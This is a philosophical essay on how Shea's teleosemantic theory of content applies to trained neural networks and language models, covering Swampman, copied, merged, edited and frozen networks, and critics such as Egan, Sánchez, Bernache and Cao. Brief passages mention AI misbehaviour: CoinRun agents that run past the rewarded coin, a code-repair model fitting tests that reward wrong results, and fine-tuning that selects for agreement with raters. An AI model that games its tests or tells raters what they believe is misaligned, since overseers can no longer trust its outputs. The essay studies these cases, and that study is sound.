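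He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A fly controls the frog's cell, which stops firing when the fly goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, because people who had encountered fires wrote about them, but no fire controls the model's states in this way. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

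The Mars example shows that a model can be badly out of date, but not that its states lack content, because a system must represent something to be out of date. An Earth map is useless on Mars because it represents Earth, and a rat can misrepresent where its food is after someone has moved the food. On a theory that bases content on history, past conditions of success make such errors possible.

Requiring live coupling would also exclude cases that Shea accepts. In the device on a line, *t* would stay at 10 even if someone removed the power source. Kimus can represent a direction as free of snorfs without ever encountering a snorf. The requirement would face the same problem with human memory and testimony, as the uranium example shows.

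Cojocariu's point about borrowing is harder to answer. In Shea's clearest cases of learning, an action's consequences affect the learner, even when the action is only pressing a key to earn money. A language model's reward depends on someone else's judgement of its text. Shea's definition doesn't require the learner to benefit, so the model can still have task functions. But borrowing affects which functions it has, and on this point Cojocariu's objection supports the view that fine-tuning on raters' judgements selects for agreement with the raters' beliefs.

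He proposes instead that grounding is an achievement of organisms, which encounter things as mattering to them, and that language then coordinates with this experience. He concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. Even if he is right, Shea's theory isn't meant to explain this kind of grounding. The subpersonal states it describes don't depend on experience, and researchers who alter a model's activations can examine how it produces its text as well as the text itself.

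### What the sentences mean

The meaning of a model's sentences is a separate question from what its internal states are about. English speakers' conventions give the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" its meaning. A classifier's label "cat" gets its meaning in much the same way, whatever the classifier's middle layers represent.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a model's states are about the world and help to cause its sentences, then those sentences are about the world too, without depending on a reader's interpretation. Grindrod argues instead, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, that linguistic meaning depends on an existing language, so a model's sentences can be meaningful even if its internal states don't meet the conditions for mental content. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) defends the more limited claim that language models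 may have a derivative form of reference that they inherit through language.

A sentence can differ in content from the internal states that produce it. A simple program that prints the stored sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has no state that represents Australia, but anyone who reads English can learn the capital from the output. A model could also have a state that accurately tracks the real capital and still give the false answer "Sydney", because it is imitating someone who is bad at geography.

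In the octopus story, the castaway takes the octopus's signal for "coconut" to be about coconuts because of a convention among English speakers. It is debatable whether the octopus can take part in that convention, since it doesn't know that the signals are part of a language. But even if its message is about coconuts, that doesn't show that anything inside the octopus is. Similarly, we can't infer from a model's true and informative sentences that its internal states represent the facts, and if those states represented only text, that wouldn't make its sentences meaningless.

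### Tools and checked results

Many of these disagreements depend on who or what provides the feedback. Suppose engineers train a model to repair programs without using raters. It reads the code and an error report, edits a file, and earns a reward only if the program then passes tests that the model can't see. One of its internal states occurs when a certain function fails on an empty list. The state could represent that the error report mentions an empty list, that programmers would call this a fault, or that the function really does fail.

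On Shea's account, the fault is now a good candidate for the state's content. Suppose the report identifies the right fault in 92% of cases, the state always matches the report, and the repair works whenever the state matches the real fault. The model then succeeds 92% of the time. The state's match with the report can't be improved, but a perfect match with the fault would raise the success rate to 100%. The report has the same role as the lamplight did for the device on the line. If the tests consistently reward a wrong result, however, the state's content may be closer to *the tests will reject this* than to *this function fails*.

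On Williams's approach, researchers would run the same experiment but measure success by how many repairs pass. They would alter the activations to match either the program's real behaviour or the usual wording of error reports. If the model relies on a state that tracks the program, the first change should lead to more passing repairs than the second.

Coelho Mollo and Millière would also expect content about the program, since training now selects states that help bring about a result outside the text. In a later post about their paper, they point to robots whose training connects perception, action and success in this way. They ask whether the content of a system that uses tools belongs to the language model, to a planning component, or to the whole loop of actions and results. They also suggest that the contents may not match human concepts. The repair model might track a kind of fault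 that matters for passing tests but that programmers have no word for.

The argument in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* would need an extension to cover models trained on whether their code passes tests, because its account of fine-tuning refers to text and annotations. A test reflects its author's belief about what the program should do, so a defender of the argument could say that the model's states represent that expectation. But whether the program meets the expectation depends on what happens when it runs, not on anyone's opinion of it.

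On Cojocariu's view, the model still lacks grounding even if it repairs every program. His point about coupling has less force here, because the program's behaviour affects the result the model receives. But the model has no needs of its own that depend on the repair, and Cojocariu says adding a camera to a system trained on large batches of data still wouldn't give it the kind of experience he has in mind. On Yetman's account, the state represents the fault if it carries information about the fault and plays a causal role in robust, fault-related behaviour, whether the reward came from raters or from tests.

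Giving tools to a trained model without training it further is a different case. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks instructions into steps that a separate system carries out. Nothing the robot does changes the language model, so they conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. Their reasoning implies that if a chatbot gained access to a search engine, it could give many more true answers, but its internal states would have the same functions as before.

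## Systems with no history, and networks that are copied or edited

On Shea's account, a network with the same weights as a trained one, but no training of its own, would have none of the trained network's functions, even though nobody could tell the two apart by using them or inspecting their weights. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a human version of this case in 1987.

### Swampman

Millikan's *On Swampkinds* begins with a story from Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body as he stands nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson nevertheless thought Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, having never met them, and didn't mean anything by the sounds he made.

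Davidson's reason was that Swampman had no past dealings with the world. Purely evolutionary teleosemantics, which derives functions only from natural selection, has the more extreme consequence that Swampman's states would still have no content after he had lived for forty years, made friends and learned to cook. Versions that treat learning as a kind of selection can avoid this, but they still imply that his states have no content at first.

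Shea gives intuitions about such cases little weight, because he sees no reason why people's intuitions about subpersonal states should be reliable. But he thinks anyone who bases content on history has to explain why content should depend on it. His own answer covers only simple subpersonal systems, and he leaves open the possibility that a swamp human would have contentful thoughts and conscious states from the start.

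### The earthquake device and the swamp monkeys

Shea imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop accidentally assembles the device that moves along a line. Suppose its target state *t* is 10, so it stops at position 10 wherever it starts. Then a random event changes *t* to 7, and the device reliably stops at 7. It could now be described as failing to reach 10 or as succeeding at something new, and Shea says that nothing about the device so far favours either description.

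Now suppose there is a power source at 10, and the device recharged there before *t* changed. Reaching 10 is part of the reason the device is still running and still disposed to go there, so stopping at 7 is a failure. Shea appeals here to the device's persistence, the weakest of his sources of function. But stopping at 7 is also a failure if recharging sets the value of *t*, as it does in the version of the device that learns.

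In that version, functions can arise very quickly. The device's first run to 10 is neither a success nor a failure, but once the device has recharged, an identical second run is a success.

Shea's other example is a pair of macaques that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, grasps it and eats it. The other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape, which brings it nothing. Shea says that at first neither monkey is getting anything right or wrong. The grapes then reinforce the successful monkey's way of reaching and help keep it alive, so getting grapes becomes one of its task functions.

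Strictly, then, the monkey isn't failing when it misses, even after several days without food, unless it has started to learn. A person who has just put on prism goggles misses by nearly the same angle but does fail, because earlier successful reaches stabilized the person's ability to reach things. This difference would remain even if both made the same movement and missed by the same distance.

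Shea calls his view a "very modern history" theory of functions, after Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, in which a trait's function depends on its most recent evolutionary past. Shea also includes what an individual has recently learned, so a swamp creature can soon have states with content.

### Is there anything to explain without a history?

Shea argues that this is the right result, because content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails, and a system with no history has no successes or failures to explain. He admits that the workshop example relies on intuition, and that someone could define success as whatever outcome a system produces robustly.

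Shea describes two more swamp systems to show what is wrong with that definition. Catcher robustly catches moving objects. Misser just as robustly reaches slightly to one side, so that each object bounces off the edge of its hand. If robust outcomes are successes, then Misser succeeds when it misses and fails when it happens to make a catch. If a chance change inside Catcher made it behave like Misser, the definition would count its misses as successes rather than mistakes. A swamp human who robustly picked and ate poisonous berries would also be behaving successfully. Shea wants a theory on which a system can make the same error every time, like a guided missile that misrepresents its location and always lands a kilometre north of its target.

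The simple definition does better than Shea suggests, because it allows for occasional failures. If Catcher catches 19 objects out of 20, it fails once, and a misjudgement of that object's path could explain why. So there is something to explain before the system has any history. But if damage makes Catcher drop 19 out of 20, the definition counts the drops as successes and the single catch as a failure. That would be a serious drawback for studying neural networks, where persistent errors are often the important ones. Under this definition, the agent that ran past the coin would have made no mistake, because it moved right so robustly.

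*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, discusses another account of meaning that does not depend on history. On this view, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can best understand them as optimized to match the world, even though nothing optimized them. But it is hard to say what counts as a match. For the device on the line, for instance, only its past recharging determined whether a position reading was 3 too high or correct on a different scale.

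Shea also argues, without relying on intuitions about success, that a swamp system falls outside the natural cluster that makes content informative. It has a mechanism for producing robust outcomes but no history that explains why it has that mechanism, so Shea thinks attributing content to it explains much less.

That is a good reason to treat history as part of the most useful notion of content, but it doesn't show that a swamp system has no content of any kind. We could still predict what Catcher would do by treating its states as representing an object's path. Shea's conditions are only sufficient for content, so they don't rule this possibility out.

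### Millikan's and Papineau's replies

Millikan answers the Swampman objection by explaining why we can generalise about people. As Shea explains her argument, people are alike because natural selection shaped the ancestors they share. Swampman has no such ancestors, so what we know about people gives us no reason to expect anything of him, and any prediction about him that comes true does so by accident.

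Shea replies that we could predict Swampman's fall from a cliff, because generalisations about gravity apply to every physical object. Millikan therefore needs to show that generalisations about content, unlike those about gravity, depend on ancestry. Shea thinks his natural cluster supplies the missing argument by giving history a role in what content explains.

Papineau used to say that a good theory could overrule intuitions about Swampman. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, he recalls changing his reply after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. He first tried answering that Swamppeople might be conscious. But most people think it is acceptable to kill conscious animals for food, and what makes killing a person worse seems to include the person's plans and relationships, which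 require representation.

Papineau now compares the case with water. Water is H₂O, but a thirsty traveller on another planet would gladly drink a different liquid that looked and tasted the same and quenched thirst just as well. We care about the role water plays, and the traveller's choice doesn't show that chemists are wrong about what fills that role here. Likewise, we would care about Swamppeople because their states play the role of beliefs and desires, even if in the actual world only states with a history of selection fill that role.

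This defence works only if swamp cases are imaginary. Papineau accepts that if there were many real Swamppeople, a history of selection wouldn't fill the role of belief, and the theory would be false.

The philosopher Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water fails, because being H₂O explains how water behaves, whereas Swampman behaves just like a person despite having no history of selection. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that the nature of a kind has to explain why its typical features occur together across all its members, but needn't explain how each member comes to have them. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, because natural selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. Many animals have separately evolved ways of representing the world, and these also share features, such as recognising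 the same thing from varied stimuli, forming intermediate representations and improving through learning. Papineau concludes that the selection pressures behind these similarities are part of what representation is.

Papineau grants that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. Shea had already argued, against an earlier version of Papineau's view, that Papineau conceded too much. His reason was that generalisations covering both people and Swamppeople also cover many other systems, so they are less informative about each one.

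Trained networks pose a harder problem for Papineau than for Shea. Natural selection didn't shape them, yet many recognise things from varied inputs by way of intermediate states. If training is the kind of selection within a lifetime that Papineau accepts as a source of functions, networks fit his theory. If it isn't, they are actual systems that share features of representation without the history he considers essential. Shea needs to show only that training is an instance of learning with feedback, which he already lists as a source of function in its own right.

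### Could a theory do without history?

Some philosophers agree that content depends on functions but base functions on how a system works now. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, discusses two such theories. Timothy Schroeder says functions come from regulation, so whatever produces a representation must be disposed to change it when it doesn't match the world. Bence Nanay says a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this to representations that directly guide action, such as those of a cup's location, size and weight when someone picks it up.

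Both theories rely on dispositions, which are hard to specify. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film wouldn't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because the film only stops it from dissolving. A knight's armour, by contrast, arguably does make the knight less vulnerable. So whenever we attribute a disposition to something, we have to decide whether to include its surroundings.

Hundertmark argues that this creates a dilemma. If the animal's actual body and surroundings count, then on Schroeder's theory a person's visual states lose their content when they put on a blindfold, because their visual system is no longer disposed to correct those states to match the scene. But people can have visual images in complete darkness. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal too badly injured for anything it does to improve its fitness. The animal's representations would lose their content,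 and since Nanay uses representations to distinguish actions from mere movements, it would no longer be able to act.

The alternative is to ask what the system would do in standard conditions, with healthy eyes, enough light and everything properly connected. But Hundertmark argues that standard conditions are those in which a system works as designed, and that in biology design depends on past selection, so the theory would still depend on history.

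Shea considers it most promising to base functions on what a type of system does, rather than on what each individual is disposed to do. However, this requires a way to sort individuals into types, and he doubts it would give Swampman any representational content.

The step from standard conditions to history is the weakest part of the argument. An opponent could, for instance, define standard conditions as the most common ones. Under that definition, if a wildlife park used a cat classifier on thousands of foxes, foxes would become its standard input, and labelling them "cat" might stop being an error. Engineers could instead specify the conditions they built the classifier for, but then its functions would depend on its design history.

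Shea's robustness requirement also depends on the conditions we consider, but he asks whether the outcome was robust when something stabilized it. A system can therefore keep a task function it can no longer perform. For example, a classifier can still have the function of recognising cats when a lens cap covers its camera.

Hundertmark also mentions the complaint that historical theories make content unknowable because we usually don't know the relevant history. This is less of a problem for networks, because their engineers can record every training example and every change to the weights. But people who download a finished model often can't see those records, so they may be in much the same position as a biologist studying an animal.

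Shea's account wouldn't be better without history, because a theory without it has trouble allowing both for persistent errors and for functions that survive damage. The account needs some history, but for a network, training can be all of it.

### Copied, merged, edited and frozen networks

Shea wrote his definitions mainly with animals in mind, so applying them to the cases below requires some inference, and he might reject any of the conclusions. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one system. In his definition of a robust outcome, the system S can be an individual or a lineage, such as a species, but he associates natural selection with lineages and learning with individuals. An animal's brain stays with the animal that learned, whereas engineers can copy a network's weights to another machine in seconds.

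#### A random file that matches a trained network

Suppose a random number generator produced a file of weights identical to a trained classifier's. Even for a network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance would be about 1 in 10^4,816, so the case, like Swampman, is extremely unlikely. A network with these weights would label cats as robustly as the trained one, but neither training nor a designer would have helped produce that outcome. It would therefore have no task function, and its middle layers would have no content of the kind Shea describes.

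An engineer could give a network with no history a task function by choosing it to sort photographs. Shea accepts that using a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating at night gives the worm a function by design. But any content that depended on the network's function would derive from the engineer's intentions.

The case is different if a machine tries random files and keeps one when it gives the right labels. In Shea's example, *t* changes at random until the device recharges, and he counts this as learning. By the same reasoning, the machine has learned to label cats, because its past success explains why it now uses that file. The file hasn't learned anything, since its weights never changed. Whether labelling cats is a stabilized function therefore depends on whether we take the system to be the machine or the file.

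Training the random network further might not give it a function as quickly as Shea's swamp examples suggest. Suppose the single-weight network from earlier happened to start with *w* = 3. It would give "cat" a probability of 0.95, so a training step of size 1 would raise the weight by only 0.05. If a network were already at its lowest possible loss, the average slope would be zero, and training might leave its dispositions unchanged. It would then be hard to see how feedback could have contributed to them.

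However, many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If *w* shrank by 1.6% per step, feedback would roughly offset this and keep it near 3. Without feedback, 100 steps would reduce *w* to about 0.6 and the probability to about 0.65. Feedback therefore helps maintain the disposition, even though the weight hardly moves. Similarly, feedback must adjust or maintain the reaching of Shea's swamp monkey, and it isn't enough for a grape to follow each reach.

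#### A copy of trained weights

A copy differs from Swampman because its weights match the original's as a result of being copied from it. But if each copy is a separate individual, training contributed to the original's disposition to label cats, not to the copy's. Read strictly, Shea's clause on learning gives the copy no function. His evolutionary clause might give copies a function if people made more copies of the networks that worked best, but that would be selection among networks after training, and it couldn't apply to the first copy.

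This reading has implausible results. Companies run the same model on many machines at once, and engineers often interrupt training, save the weights and continue on different machines. If every copy were a new individual, the same wrong answer could be a mistake on the machine that did the training but not on another.

It makes more sense to treat the model as a single system that can run in many places, or to let copies inherit functions from the original. Papineau's discussion of kinds supports grouping copies together. Copies of *Moby Dick* share their words because people copied them from one original, and copies of a network share their dispositions for the same reason. But letting copies inherit functions adds to Shea's definition, because copying by itself isn't on the fixed list of stabilizing processes he chose to exclude cases like the leaky gas hose.

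#### Two trained models averaged together

Engineers sometimes combine networks by averaging their weights, but this can go wrong even when the networks compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, then by another. If both weights are 2 in one model and −2 in the other, each model multiplies its input by 4. Their averaged weights are both 0, so the merged model always outputs 0. Averaging works better here when the models' weights are similar. If the weights are 2 and 2 in one model and 2.2 and 1.8 in the other, the averages are 2.1 and 1.9, and the merged model multiplies its input by 3.99. We therefore have to test the merged model's robustness separately from that of the original models.

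The merged model may label cats robustly, but it is less clear whether that outcome is stabilized. Feedback has never changed the merged model, so it has no learning history of its own. If functions can pass to copies, it seems reasonable that they can pass to a merged model too, as long as training stabilized the same outcome in both originals. But suppose one original learned to recognise cats, the other learned to recognise cartoons, and the merged model can pick out cartoon cats. Training didn't stabilize that outcome in either original. Picking out cartoon cats could be a task function by design if the engineers merged the models for that purpose, but not if the ability surprised them.

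#### A pruned or hand-edited model

Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller. Suppose a pruned classifier still labels most cats correctly but now misses nearly every black cat. If it is the same system as before, it still has the function of labelling black cats but fails to perform it. Similarly, once Catcher has learned from catching objects, a change that makes it miss counts as damage.

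A deliberate edit can add a function to a network without removing the old one. Suppose engineers trained a model to answer truthfully, and someone later edits its weights so that it robustly names Sydney as Australia's capital. Answering "Sydney" then fails to produce the outcome that training stabilized, but it does produce the outcome the editor intended. Shea accepts that functions from different sources can conflict. If a faulty disk had changed the same weights by accident, the answer would count only as a failure.

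These verdicts depend on the edited network still being the same system. That is easy to accept if someone changes one weight in a million, but absurd if they replace every weight. Shea's definition doesn't set a threshold between these cases. Retraining the network after an edit makes the question less important, because the new training can stabilize outcomes whether or not the edited network counts as the same system.

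#### A frozen model

A model whose weights are frozen after training keeps the functions it acquired in training. Shea's definition requires that producing an outcome has stabilized it, but not that this happened recently, despite the name "very modern history". If the definition had a strict time limit, every frozen model would eventually lose its functions from training. But without any limit, a model keeps an old function even after everyone has started using the model for something else.

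Freezing matters most for a network that has never been trained. Shea makes it easier to accept that swamp systems lack content by pointing out that they will soon learn. A frozen copy of the random file never will, unless it can learn from feedback within a conversation. It could run for decades without acquiring a function from its own activity, and the survival clause doesn't apply because the network isn't an organism. Shea's account therefore has the same consequence for this network as purely evolutionary teleosemantics has for Swampman.

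### Four of the five charges

The first objection to purely etiological accounts was that they imply that systems without a history have no content. Shea weakens this objection by letting content arise from an individual's own recent learning. The objection still applies to a system at the moment it comes into existence, and to a frozen network that nobody trained or designed. Hardly any real networks are like that, but copied networks are far more common, and Shea's account needs a rule about inheritance to cover them.

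Shea largely answers the objection that learned states have only very general functions, because feedback can stabilize specific outcomes. The objection still applies to associations that don't yet guide behaviour, such as the memory of a loon's call. For networks, his answer also depends on counting error correction as learning with feedback.

He fully answers the charge that content requires a dedicated consumer, but researchers then need to know much of a network's algorithm, as they do with ALCOVE.

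Shea's preference for unmediated explanations reduces indeterminacy but doesn't eliminate it. A training history can fit two contents equally well, as it did for the agent that learned to reach yellow lines. A longer or better-recorded history wouldn't help if the two candidates had always coincided during training.

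## Whether content fixed by training explains current behaviour

The fifth charge was that past selection has nothing to do with present behaviour. A trained classifier labels the next picture using only its weights and the pixels, and it would give the same label if a random number generator had produced those weights. On Shea's account, what the classifier's states represent depends on its training, so it is unclear how that content could help to explain the label.

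### What content adds to a causal explanation

Shea discusses a monkey that gets a reward for choosing the fuller of two buckets. We could explain its movements by tracing how light reaches its eyes, how some neurons make others fire, and how its arm swings out. To explain why it gets the reward, we have to add that its brain registers the number of objects in each bucket, compares the two numbers, and directs the arm to the bucket with more. Registering one of the numbers wrongly would also explain why the monkey reached for the emptier bucket. The monkey succeeds only in the sense that it performs a task function, and Shea points out in a reply to critics that stabbing someone in the heart can also be a success in this sense.

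A sceptic can say that the causal explanation is complete without mentioning content. The world changes the system's inputs, the inputs change its internal states, and the resulting movements change the world. Shea calls this a factorized explanation and accepts that one is available even where there are representations.

The causal chain from finger to bullet is all we need to explain how the rifle fires. Saying that the firing pin's movement means *the finger has moved back* and *fire a bullet* would only relabel that chain.

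The monkey is different because it can reach the same outcome in many ways. Suppose 40 visual patterns can put a register into its state for twelve objects, and 30 different arm movements can bring the hand to the fuller bucket. A factorized explanation has to list 40 causes and 30 effects, and it leaves out that the patterns all come from twelve objects and the movements all end at the fuller bucket. Shea says that the internal states "bridge" these differences. An explanation that mentions the objects and the bucket therefore captures a pattern that the factorized one misses, and it lets us predict the effect of a 41st visual pattern. In the taxi model trained on random walks, the state for an intersection plays a similar role, because many lists of directions lead to the same place.

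Shea doesn't attribute content where no internal state connects a range of inputs to a range of outputs, even if natural selection favoured the behaviour. For example, some bacteria line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which takes them towards water without oxygen. Teleosemanticists often treat this as a simple case of representation, but the bacteria respond to a single cue in a single way, and even dead ones line up with the field.

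### Why the mechanism exists and how it works

Bridging depends only on how a system works now. A randomly generated set of weights identical to a trained classifier's would bridge the same differences between pictures. Shea needs history for another purpose, and it isn't obvious that this purpose fits with bridging.

Shea replies that we can often explain a robust outcome in two ways at once. History explains why the system has a mechanism suited to producing the outcome, while the mechanism's components and their exploitable relations explain how it does so. The two explanations overlap. For example, if a correlation between an internal state and a program's faults helps a model repair programs today, the same correlation may have increased the model's reward during training, which would explain why it still has that state.

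Sánchez argues in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* that Shea's combination of historical ingredients with ones that concern the present doesn't work. In his view, in each case either one ingredient is enough on its own or the second doesn't solve the problems that the first leaves.

Sánchez considers two readings of the requirement that a task function be both robust and stabilized. On the weak reading of "robust", every behaviour that natural selection has favoured is robust, so the requirement excludes nothing. The strong reading does exclude some systems, because it requires at least two ways of detecting the same distant fact, as in the plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light. But we can find out whether a plant has two detectors without knowing its past, so Sánchez concludes that stabilization is no longer needed to decide whether the behaviour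 calls for an explanation in terms of content.

Shea told Sánchez that robustness and stabilization are separate concepts, that laws of nature tend to make them occur together, and that robustness comes in degrees. Sánchez replies that even if natural selection designed every robust system, the facts that make a system robust needn't include how selection designed it. He also thinks that a theory meant to separate useful attributions of content from useless ones must provide a way to tell when robustness is absent.

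Trained networks help here because their outcomes can have one of the two properties without the other. A classifier that recognises cats only by their fur has a stabilized outcome that isn't robust. The CoinRun agents robustly moved right wherever the coin was, although only getting the coin earned a reward. By examining one of these agents, we could discover that it would run past a coin, but we would need its training history to tell whether doing so was a mistake. However, Sánchez is right that Shea gives no general rule for deciding which inputs count as different, which was also the difficulty with the thousand pictures of cats.

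Sánchez makes a similar complaint about how Shea chooses between contents. In the frog, he argues, natural selection alone singles out nutritious flying objects, so the cell's correlation with them adds nothing. For the number register, he thinks the correlation alone determines the content. He says we can describe people who report the number of tones and the number of dots as doing one task only if we have already decided that the register represents number in both cases. If history alone determines content, varitel semantics is just another version of teleosemantics. But if correlations alone determine it, Shea has to rely on neuroscientists' existing descriptions of their experiments, which he set out to justify.

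The frog is a poor test of Shea's account, because philosophers describe it as having just one state between what it sees and what it does, and the account is meant for systems with several. In a reply to Egan, Shea considers an animal that learns to reach for a moving object, using states that track the colour and motion of small patches. The object's direction of motion helps to explain why the behaviour was rewarded, so history determines the content of the state that guides the reach. The colour and motion of the patches appear only in the explanation of how that state comes to match the object's direction. Similarly, ALCOVE's training favoured the right box, but we had to use the algorithm to choose between six candidates for what a hidden node represents.

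The objection about number is harder to answer completely. If an experimenter pays people for reporting the right number of items, the payments depend on number whatever the people's brains represent, so we can describe the task without assuming any particular content. But if people learned to report the number of tones in one experiment and the number of dots in another, with separate rewards, we would need a further reason to call the two a single task.

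### Egan's objection that content is a convenience

Egan agrees that a factorized explanation misses patterns involving distant things, but she doesn't think we need content to describe them. We can say that one internal structure correlates with a state of the world and another with an outcome. She thinks that saying the first structure *represents* that state is only a "gloss", a convenient shorthand for the correlations that matter. The gloss lets us talk about these processes as we talk about ordinary thoughts, and call them correct or mistaken, but in her view a scientist could say everything important about how toads recognise prey in purely causal terms.

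She also argues that Shea's method for choosing contents depends on what theorists find convenient. Flies make the frog's cell fire, as do small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects, and these three causal claims are all objective. She says an explanation that starts with nutritious objects would seem more direct only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients.

Shea responds with the example of a rat that sets off for food from a place where there happens to be a black dot on the floor. One of its place cells correlates both with being at that place and with being near a black dot. The rat got the food because it set off in the right direction from that place, so its location, not the dot, helped to stabilize the behaviour. An explanation that mentions the location may also be easier to follow, but this doesn't determine the content. Shea compares this to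 the length of a text, which depends on its word count even though longer texts tend to be harder to explain.

This is a good answer to the charge that Shea's choice is just a preference. Egan's three claims are about what makes the cell fire, whereas Shea's is about what made the behaviour last, and the candidates don't explain that equally well. Egan could still ask why we should explain stabilization rather than firing. Shea's reason is that he wants to explain success. That is a choice of question, but the causal facts then determine the answer.

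On whether we need content at all, Shea says that correlations can explain how an organism robustly produces an outcome but not why that outcome counts as a success. Egan could account for this by adding functions to her description. In his book, Shea considers critics who want to use correlations, functions and the rest without mentioning representation. If they treat these as separate ingredients, their explanations will be complicated and miss that the ingredients tend to occur together. If they recognise that the ingredients form a natural cluster, he thinks the only remaining disagreement is about the word "representation".

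Egan denies that the disagreement is merely verbal, because she thinks the cluster explains success without content. But if her explanation includes functions as well as correlations, it already contains everything Shea means by content. She has shown that content isn't an additional cause, but Shea doesn't claim that it is.

Whether researchers call a pattern in a network a representation can still matter. They have good evidence that a pattern in Othello-GPT correlates with an opponent's disc and that later layers use it. Saying that the pattern *represents* an opponent's disc also implies that the pattern is wrong when it occurs without one, which probes and interventions alone can't show.

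### Does content come too late to explain anything?

In *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, Bernache (2025) grants for the sake of argument that Shea has identified real representations, but argues that, as representations, they are just by-products of processing and don't do anything. He classifies Shea's theory as an output theory, on which a state's content depends on its effects. If a state has content only because the system uses it in a certain way, the content can't explain why the system uses it that way. Even if a state acquires content as soon as the system starts to run the relevant algorithm, he says, the processing is already under way without that content.

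One could avoid this conclusion by saying that states have content before a system learns to use them. Cummins and his collaborators argue that training a network only makes sense on this view. If its input patterns had no content at first, they say, its early responses wouldn't be errors, and there would be no reason to change the weights. Bernache isn't convinced, because we can have a standard for a task, such as the target in supervised training, without assuming that the patterns represent anything.

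A better reply for Shea is that the use that determines content comes before the behaviour we want to explain. The device on a line recharged in the past, and this gave its position reading, *r*, a content. That content can then explain why the device succeeds today without circularity. Bernache could still correctly object that an identical device with no past would move in exactly the same way. The order of events alone therefore does not give content any causal power.

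Shea leaves open whether content has any causal power. He borrows a distinction from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who argue that a property can explain a result even if other properties cause it. A square peg won't fit into a round hole of the same area. The resistance of the wood at particular points stops it, but the peg's squareness explains why it will meet resistance somewhere, whichever way we turn it. Similarly, if the monkey's registers are correct, the monkey will tend to choose the fuller bucket, whatever pattern of light it sees and whichever way it moves its arm.

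Bernache discusses an attempt by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski to show that representation has a causal role. They argue that changing the structure of an internal map affects the system's success only by changing how well the map matches its target. Bernache objects that we could say the same of a component that represents nothing. For example, filing down a key stops it opening a door, and a new lock that fits the filed key would make it work again, but the key doesn't represent the lock. He is right that such an experiment can't establish representation by itself. But Shea also requires an algorithm and a task function, so the objection doesn't show that his theory would count the key as a representation.

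When the device on a line reaches position 10, the current match between *r* and the device's position helps to explain why. The device's history determines which match between *r* and the world counts as correct, but it doesn't move the device along the line.

### Scientists who don't study the history

If content depends on history, scientists should presumably look into a system's history before they say what its states represent. But in *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, Cao observes that cognitive scientists and neuroscientists freely posit representations without mentioning evolution. She suggests that the concept of representation we want is about how a system is now, even though the best-known naturalistic theories are about its past.

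Shea's reply to a different critic also applies here. He says his account can be true of what neuroscientists study even if they don't realise that representation depends on function. How we can tell that a system has representations is a separate question from what makes it have them. He compares this to explaining why a forest with dark tree trunks has more dark moths than light ones. We can explain the difference by talking about predators, without mentioning natural selection, even though natural selection is taking place.

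This explains how scientists can often identify content correctly without studying a system's history, as long as its present workings are a good guide to its past. That assumption is reasonable for an animal in its usual surroundings but riskier for a network. For example, someone who saw the CoinRun agents only on levels with randomly placed coins would probably think that their function was to move right.

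Cao proposes an alternative that keeps the forces behind selection and learning but not the history. On her view, a trait's function is what it is currently under selection pressure to do. For a network, the loss takes the place of evolutionary fitness. The loss for every possible set of weights forms a landscape, and training pushes the network downhill. If a network is at the bottom of a valley, its function is to do whatever keeps it there, however it arrived.

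On Cao's account, a random file of weights that already has the lowest possible loss could have a function before any training, because training would correct any change that raised its loss.

But it's unclear which loss landscape a network is in once training has stopped. The same weights have one loss for labelling cats and another for labelling foxes, and nothing is adjusting them to reduce either. To choose between these losses, we would have to appeal either to how engineers trained the network, which reintroduces its history, or to what people want from it now.

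### A network trained for one thing and used for another

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, takes the second option. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives something its content.) The abstract proposes that an AI system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if engineers trained it only to predict text.

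If the whole system has the deployment function G, and a component contributes to G by doing F, then doing F is the component's function. For example, if a state helps the chatbot answer questions by carrying information about capital cities, then carrying that information is the state's function. When it carries the wrong information, it misrepresents.

Hurshman (2024) argues that components of opaque networks have no functions that derive from people's intentions. A watchmaker knows what each gear is for, but engineers don't choose what happens in the middle layers of a network and usually don't know what the parts do. Hurshman concludes that engineers lack the beliefs that such functions require.

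According to the abstract's reply, people can give a component a function without knowing anything about it. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, and the plates helped it do so. Under the proposal, forming these plates was therefore the minerals' function.

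The example shows that a part can serve its makers' purpose without their knowledge, but not that intention alone gives the part its function. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because earlier structures had lasted, the minerals also had a history of selection. The first batch would be a better test. Its minerals contributed to what the builders wanted, but someone who shares Hurshman's view could say that this was just luck. The best defence of the proposal is that a batch without the plates would be defective, given what the builders wanted. This defence is plausible and applies equally well to a network.

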